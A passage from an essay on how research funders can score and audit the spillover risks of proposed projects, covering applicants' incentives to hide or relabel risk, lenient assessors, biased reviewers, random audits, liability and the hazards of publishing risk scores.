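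The calculation's main assumption is that applicants know their true risk. The mousepox researchers didn't foresee their result, so no penalty could have made them declare it. The calculation also assumes that someone can detect a hidden risk. An auditor has to show what the applicant knew when applying, perhaps from notebooks or earlier drafts. If the applicant wrote nothing down, *q* may be close to zero, and then no penalty is large enough. The other assumptions are that the applicant cares only about money, can pay the penalty, and treats a small chance of a large loss the same as a certain loss of the average amount. A smaller threat would deter a researcher who dreads losing their career.

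*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives a condition of the same form for people who cause harm and can report themselves. They report if the certain penalty for confessing is no larger than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of detection. An authority that sets the two equal deters as much harm as it would without self-reporting, and it saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who confess. A research funder saves less because it has to look more closely at projects with a declared risk.

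Kaplow and Shavell's results on whom to audit apply better to research funding. The authority should audit people who report no harm at the highest rate, and audit the others less the more harm they admit. Suppose applicants can declare no risk, a moderate risk or a severe risk, and lose $0, $300,000 or $700,000 in expected funding as a result. Suppose also that the most anyone can lose in total is $2.5 million. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the least auditing that keeps everyone honest covers 28 percent of the "no risk" declarations, 18 percent of the "moderate" ones and none of the "severe" ones. If a funder audited only the "no risk" declarations, applicants with a severe risk would be tempted to declare a moderate one.

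Mistaken audits make heavy penalties harder to defend. In the model, a strong enough threat makes everyone with something to report confess, so anyone punished for a false report is innocent. Suppose auditors check 28 percent of applications that declare no risk and wrongly condemn 5 percent of the harmless projects they check. With a penalty of $2.5 million, an applicant with a harmless project loses $35,000 on average by truthfully declaring no risk. Declaring an imaginary risk costs only $10,000 on average if the funder would still approve the project 99 percent of the time. A penalty large enough to make applicants with dangerous projects report honestly can therefore lead applicants with harmless projects to declare false risks and fill the review queue.

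### Relabelling and stopping at the threshold

An applicant who can get funding by relabelling work doesn't have to lie about its risk. Tax records provide an unusually good measure of relabelling. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that cut a company's income tax to 15 percent if it spent a large enough share of its revenue on research and development and met some looser conditions. Before 2008, the threshold was 5 percent of revenue and the normal tax rate for domestic companies was 33 percent. The government then introduced thresholds of 3, 4 and 6 percent, depending on a company's sales.

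Many companies reported spending just enough to qualify. In 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by an estimated 25 percent among large firms and 10 percent among small ones. But other administrative expenses fell sharply among companies at the threshold, and a company that really does more research has no obvious reason to spend less on administration. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of the reported research spending was other spending relabelled as research.

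Chinese accounting rules list research under administrative expenses, so companies could move an item from one line to another with little fear of discovery. Inventing an expense was harder because the tax office had invoices from the companies' business partners. A compute quota has a similar weak point. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but have more difficulty distinguishing safety research from capability research. It would therefore be easier for a company to relabel one kind of training as another than to claim training that never took place.

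The test that exposed the Chinese companies would not work for shares of compute. Because the shares add up to 100 percent, a rise in the safety share always lowers the share for capability research, customers or both, whether the company has moved chips to safety work or only relabeled jobs. Applying the new labels to old jobs is a better check.

Researchers also bend the rules to win grants and publications. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics (2018)* cites a survey by Fong and Wilhite of scholars in 18 disciplines, which found "widespread misattribution in publications and in research proposals". Most of the researchers disapproved of such manipulation, but many felt pressure to take part. Fong and Wilhite contacted more than 110,000 people and received over 12,000 responses, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The finding about proposals is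 still relevant here because applicants would declare risks in their proposals.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Where Do Your Citations Come From? (2026)* proposes a score for how far a researcher's citations come from outside their own circle, and predicts that people would raise it by publishing under several versions of their name or trading citations with strangers. Its proposed defence, which it describes as imperfect, is to label the score as approximate and use it for self-reflection. The prediction is untested, but it suggests that a spillover score would work best before funding depended on it.

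Thresholds also tempt applicants to understate expected harm. In the earlier example with a gate at an expected harm of 2, an applicant whose honest estimate was 2.3 would have an incentive to argue for 1.9. A funder could plot the declared scores and look for a cluster just below the limit. Such a cluster wouldn't prove dishonesty, because some applicants may have made their projects safer to pass, which is the gate's purpose. Chen and colleagues could separate real research from relabelled spending because they had detailed accounts, but funders have no comparable records of expected harm.

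If a funder had no threshold and instead subtracted the harm from every project's value, every applicant would gain a little by understating the risk. Chen and colleagues find that when companies can easily relabel other spending as research, a tax credit with a threshold can promote real research more cheaply than one open to everyone, because the authorities can watch fewer companies more closely. A funder with few auditors has the same reason to prefer a threshold, and can concentrate on the proposals just below it.

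### Choosing a lenient assessor

An independent assessor chosen by the applicant may be no more reliable than the applicant. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year. The researchers sent a technical agency to measure the same pollutants in the same places shortly after the auditors' visits. At factories under the normal system, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it.

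The system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. But a factory could still switch to another auditor. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take a complete set of readings.

The same problem arises whenever the assessed party picks the assessor. A laboratory could buy insurance from the company with the most optimistic risk model, and an AI company could invite the evaluators least likely to embarrass it. Under the US biology rules, the institution that would receive the grant appoints the first committee to examine a risky project. This gives the institution a conflict of interest, even though the committee's members must have none. A researcher can also keep applying to funders until one says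 yes, and that funder may simply be the most lenient.

Experts who rate their own field create a subtler problem, which can arise even if nobody chose them for their leniency. Fouchier estimated the risk of his own laboratory, Christiano judged his own contribution to RLHF, and Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in risk sheets for papers they had co-written. All of them knew details that an outsider would have missed, and their estimates could be right, but a reader can't tell how much the estimates reflect that knowledge and how much they reflect a stake in the result.

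In the Gujarat experiment, some auditors worked under both the old and the reformed system at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one. Their bias therefore depended heavily on the rules they worked under, which counts against the view, argued by some researchers, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't be impartial even if they try. A scientist's attachment to a field may be harder to remove, since a virologist whose fee comes from a neutral office still has a career in virology.

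### Reasons to exaggerate

Reviewers can have the opposite bias. If a project they approved goes wrong, everyone can see who approved it, but nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a project they refused. Suppose approving a harmful project does society ten times as much harm as refusing a good one. A reviewer who wanted the best overall result would approve any project with a chance of harm below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If the reviewer instead wanted to protect their own career, and a harmful approval would damage it 1,000 times as much as a wrong refusal, the limit would fall to about 0.1 percent.

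This argument rests on incentives, and the eight cases don't measure the distortion. The direction of the distortion also depends on whom the reviewer works for. An agency that wants to spend its research budget may lean towards approval, and under the 2017 framework the agencies sent only three projects to the review committee in about five years. A special body whose only task is to stop dangerous research would more likely lean towards refusal.

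Competitors have a simpler motive, since overstating a rival project's harm can help their own project get funded. In the earlier ranking of three projects, A had a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 4, and C was worth 2.8 after subtracting its harm. A reviewer who worked on C could keep A from being funded by raising A's harm estimate from 4 to anything above 7.2. These estimates are so uncertain that the other reviewers would have no good grounds to object.

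Politicians may gain support by calling a field reckless and lose little if the accusation is exaggerated. Companies that want to keep something secret can benefit from overstating a spillover. Anthropic gave both commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up competitors as reasons for the redactions in METR's review. Both may be true, but readers who can't see the redacted passages can't judge how much each reason counted.

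A scorer's motive doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby already wanted the pathogen experiments paused when they published their calculation, but they listed reasons why it might be too high, and anyone could check the four factors they used. A score published with its inputs is much easier to defend against both kinds of bias than a bare rating of "moderate" or 4 out of 5.

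### Separate assessors and random audits

The experiment in Gujarat also tested a remedy. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of 473 factories for a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements. They rechecked a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. The factories also polluted less, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

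A funder could copy most of this by drawing assessors from a central list, paying them from a common pool and sending some proposals to a second assessor. It would have to copy several parts together, because the experiment can't show which of them produced the effect. Two pollution readings from the same chimney should agree, but two honest experts may disagree about misuse in 20 years' time, so a second assessor is a weaker check than a second reading.

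Using independent assessors has two drawbacks that probably matter more than their fees. In a specialised field, the few people who understand an experiment are often collaborators or rivals of the researchers running it, so a strict rule on independence could leave the decision to someone who doesn't understand the work. An assessor with no stake in the research budget also loses nothing by refusing good projects. The funder could limit this by asking the assessor only to estimate the risk and making the final decision itself.

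Random audits can catch some of what a separate assessor misses, and they also deter people whose projects nobody audits. Their cost depends strongly on how the funder treats honest applicants. In the earlier example of an agency with 10,000 projects, 9,500 had negative answers. Detecting 28 percent of hidden risks would take 2,660 audits a year, even if audits never missed a risk. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $26.6 million. If the agency approved 90 percent of projects with declared risks after a redesign, it would need to detect only 4 percent of hidden risks, and the audits would cost $3.8 million.

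Audits also have to be hard to predict. Kaplow and Shavell explain that some people report falsely because they know their circumstances make detection unlikely. Others underestimate the penalty or don't realise what they have done, like a company that doesn't know one of its chemicals is regulated. Audits help with overconfident applicants, but those who don't realise they are misreporting need clear definitions and examples. Kaplow and Shavell also find that reports of minor harms may not be worth the cost of processing them, which supports exempting routine experiments, such as standard drug-resistance tests, from declaration.

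### Several estimates and later outcomes

Asking several assessors makes it harder for one biased person to decide the result. If three people put a project's harm at 4, 4 and 40, the average is 16 but the median is 4. If a rival gave the 40, they would have to recruit a second assessor to change the median. The assessors should write down their figures before they talk, or the first confident speaker may determine everyone's figures.

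The rule for combining the answers can do more damage than the bias. Suppose five assessors each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless project. About 41 percent of harmless projects will be blocked if one objection is enough, but fewer than 1 percent if three are required. But a majority rule would also let through a project whose danger only one specialist can see, so a single objection should lead to a closer look rather than a refusal.

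Adding assessors makes more work for people who are already scarce and exposes potentially dangerous plans to more readers. It also helps little if the assessors all share a background, because five influenza researchers may make the same optimistic assumption about quarantine, which five biosecurity campaigners may all reject. The funder should therefore publish, or at least record, the spread of the estimates. Two estimates for the influenza experiments differed by a factor of 40 million, and averaging them would have hidden the fact that nobody knew how large the risk was.

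A funder could compare scores with what later happened. It could ask assessors for the probability of specific events within a few years, such as another group using the method for a different purpose, and grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which measures error. This rewards honesty, because misreporting raises an assessor's expected error by the square of the difference between the reported probability and the one they believe. Someone who believes 20 percent but reports 5 percent raises their expected score from 0.16 to 0.1825.

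For rare catastrophes, this incentive almost disappears. An assessor who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 but reports zero adds only one hundred-millionth to the expected score, and decades without a disaster wouldn't expose the error. The funder can therefore use the method to find out who is good at predicting ordinary spillovers, but would have to assume that the same people are also good at judging pandemics.

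Making people liable for actual harm is a stronger way to use outcomes. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models two competing technologies whose harms are unknown at first, and compares ways of intervening once there is evidence of harm. In the model, banning the use of a harmful technology is better for society than banning research on it. A tax does at least as well as the ban on use, and liability for actual harm does at least as well as the tax. Under liability, people take into account the harm they themselves expect, including harm that no regulator has yet confirmed. An applicant facing liability would gain less by giving the funder a low risk score.

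This ranking depends on the size of the harm. Gans mainly considers technologies that do more harm than good at first but become worthwhile after a further improvement. The case for a ban is stronger when the harm exceeds even the improved technology's benefits, a description that fits mirror bacteria better than an ordinary AI tool. In the main model, people also learn about harm only by using a technology, so somebody has to suffer the harm first. Gans leaves for later work how firms and researchers might respond strategically to expected regulation, so the result doesn't show that liability is hard to game. For example, a laboratory could put its riskiest work in a small company with too few assets to pay damages.

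### Protecting people who disclose

A researcher may discover the danger halfway through a project. Suppose $600,000 of the grant is left, the chance of detection is 2 percent and the penalty for concealment is $2.5 million. Staying silent costs $50,000 on average, while reporting costs the whole $600,000 if the funder stops the project and takes the money back. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, reporting should cost the researcher no more than $50,000. The funder could meet this limit by letting the researcher spend at least $550,000 of the remaining money on safer work.

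Kaplow and Shavell observe that, in practice, confessing often reduces penalties only modestly, even when detection is far from certain. The US biology rules may have this fault, since they can penalise someone who failed in good faith to recognise a dangerous result. If so, a researcher who realises months later that a result is dangerous has a reason to keep quiet. Early disclosure is valuable because other people can still delay a paper or prepare a defence.

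If reporting a danger carried no penalty, though, an applicant could start a project known to be dangerous, keep the grant until the danger became obvious and then report it. Protection should therefore cover only results the applicant didn't expect, and the funder would need a record of what the applicant expected at the start.

Protecting assistants and students who report a concealed risk would also help, by raising the chance of detection. If that chance rose from 2 to 10 percent, the penalty needed in the original example would fall from $35 million to $7 million. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and each of these would require an investigation and perhaps take up months of a colleague's time. But people who work in a laboratory can notice things that an auditor with two days to review a proposal would miss.

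### The hazard of publishing scores

Most of these remedies work better when scores and funding decisions are public. Other scientists can then challenge a score, and a funder can learn that nine others have refused the same project. But a public ranking of projects by spillover risk would also guide anyone looking for dangerous methods. A high score from a respected panel indicates that the danger is serious and the method likely to work. The written reasons could be more useful to an attacker than the score, because they might explain which step matters and how someone could misuse it.

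The hazard depends on the level of detail. A funder reveals little by saying it won't pay for mirror bacteria, because scientists have discussed the idea openly since 1992. If the funder said which of three proposals to modify a named virus scored highest, an attacker would learn whose laboratory to watch. Removing the names may not be enough in a small field, where a reader could identify the only group able to do the experiment.

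A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring method, the number of projects in each broad category and how often assessors disagreed, merging any category with only a few projects. Applicants should see their own scores and the reasons for them, so they can correct mistakes and redesign their projects. Auditors and other funders could see individual scores under a duty of confidentiality, which would keep some of the protection against a single over-optimistic funder.

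Even this limited secrecy would prevent outsiders from seeing whether a panel was lenient towards famous laboratories or harsh towards unpopular fields, and an assessor who wanted to block a rival's project would face fewer critics. The funder could release older scores once the methods were public and defences existed, as long as someone without a stake in the original decisions chose the date. Some scores would still stay secret for decades, and those would probably be the ones the public most wanted to check.
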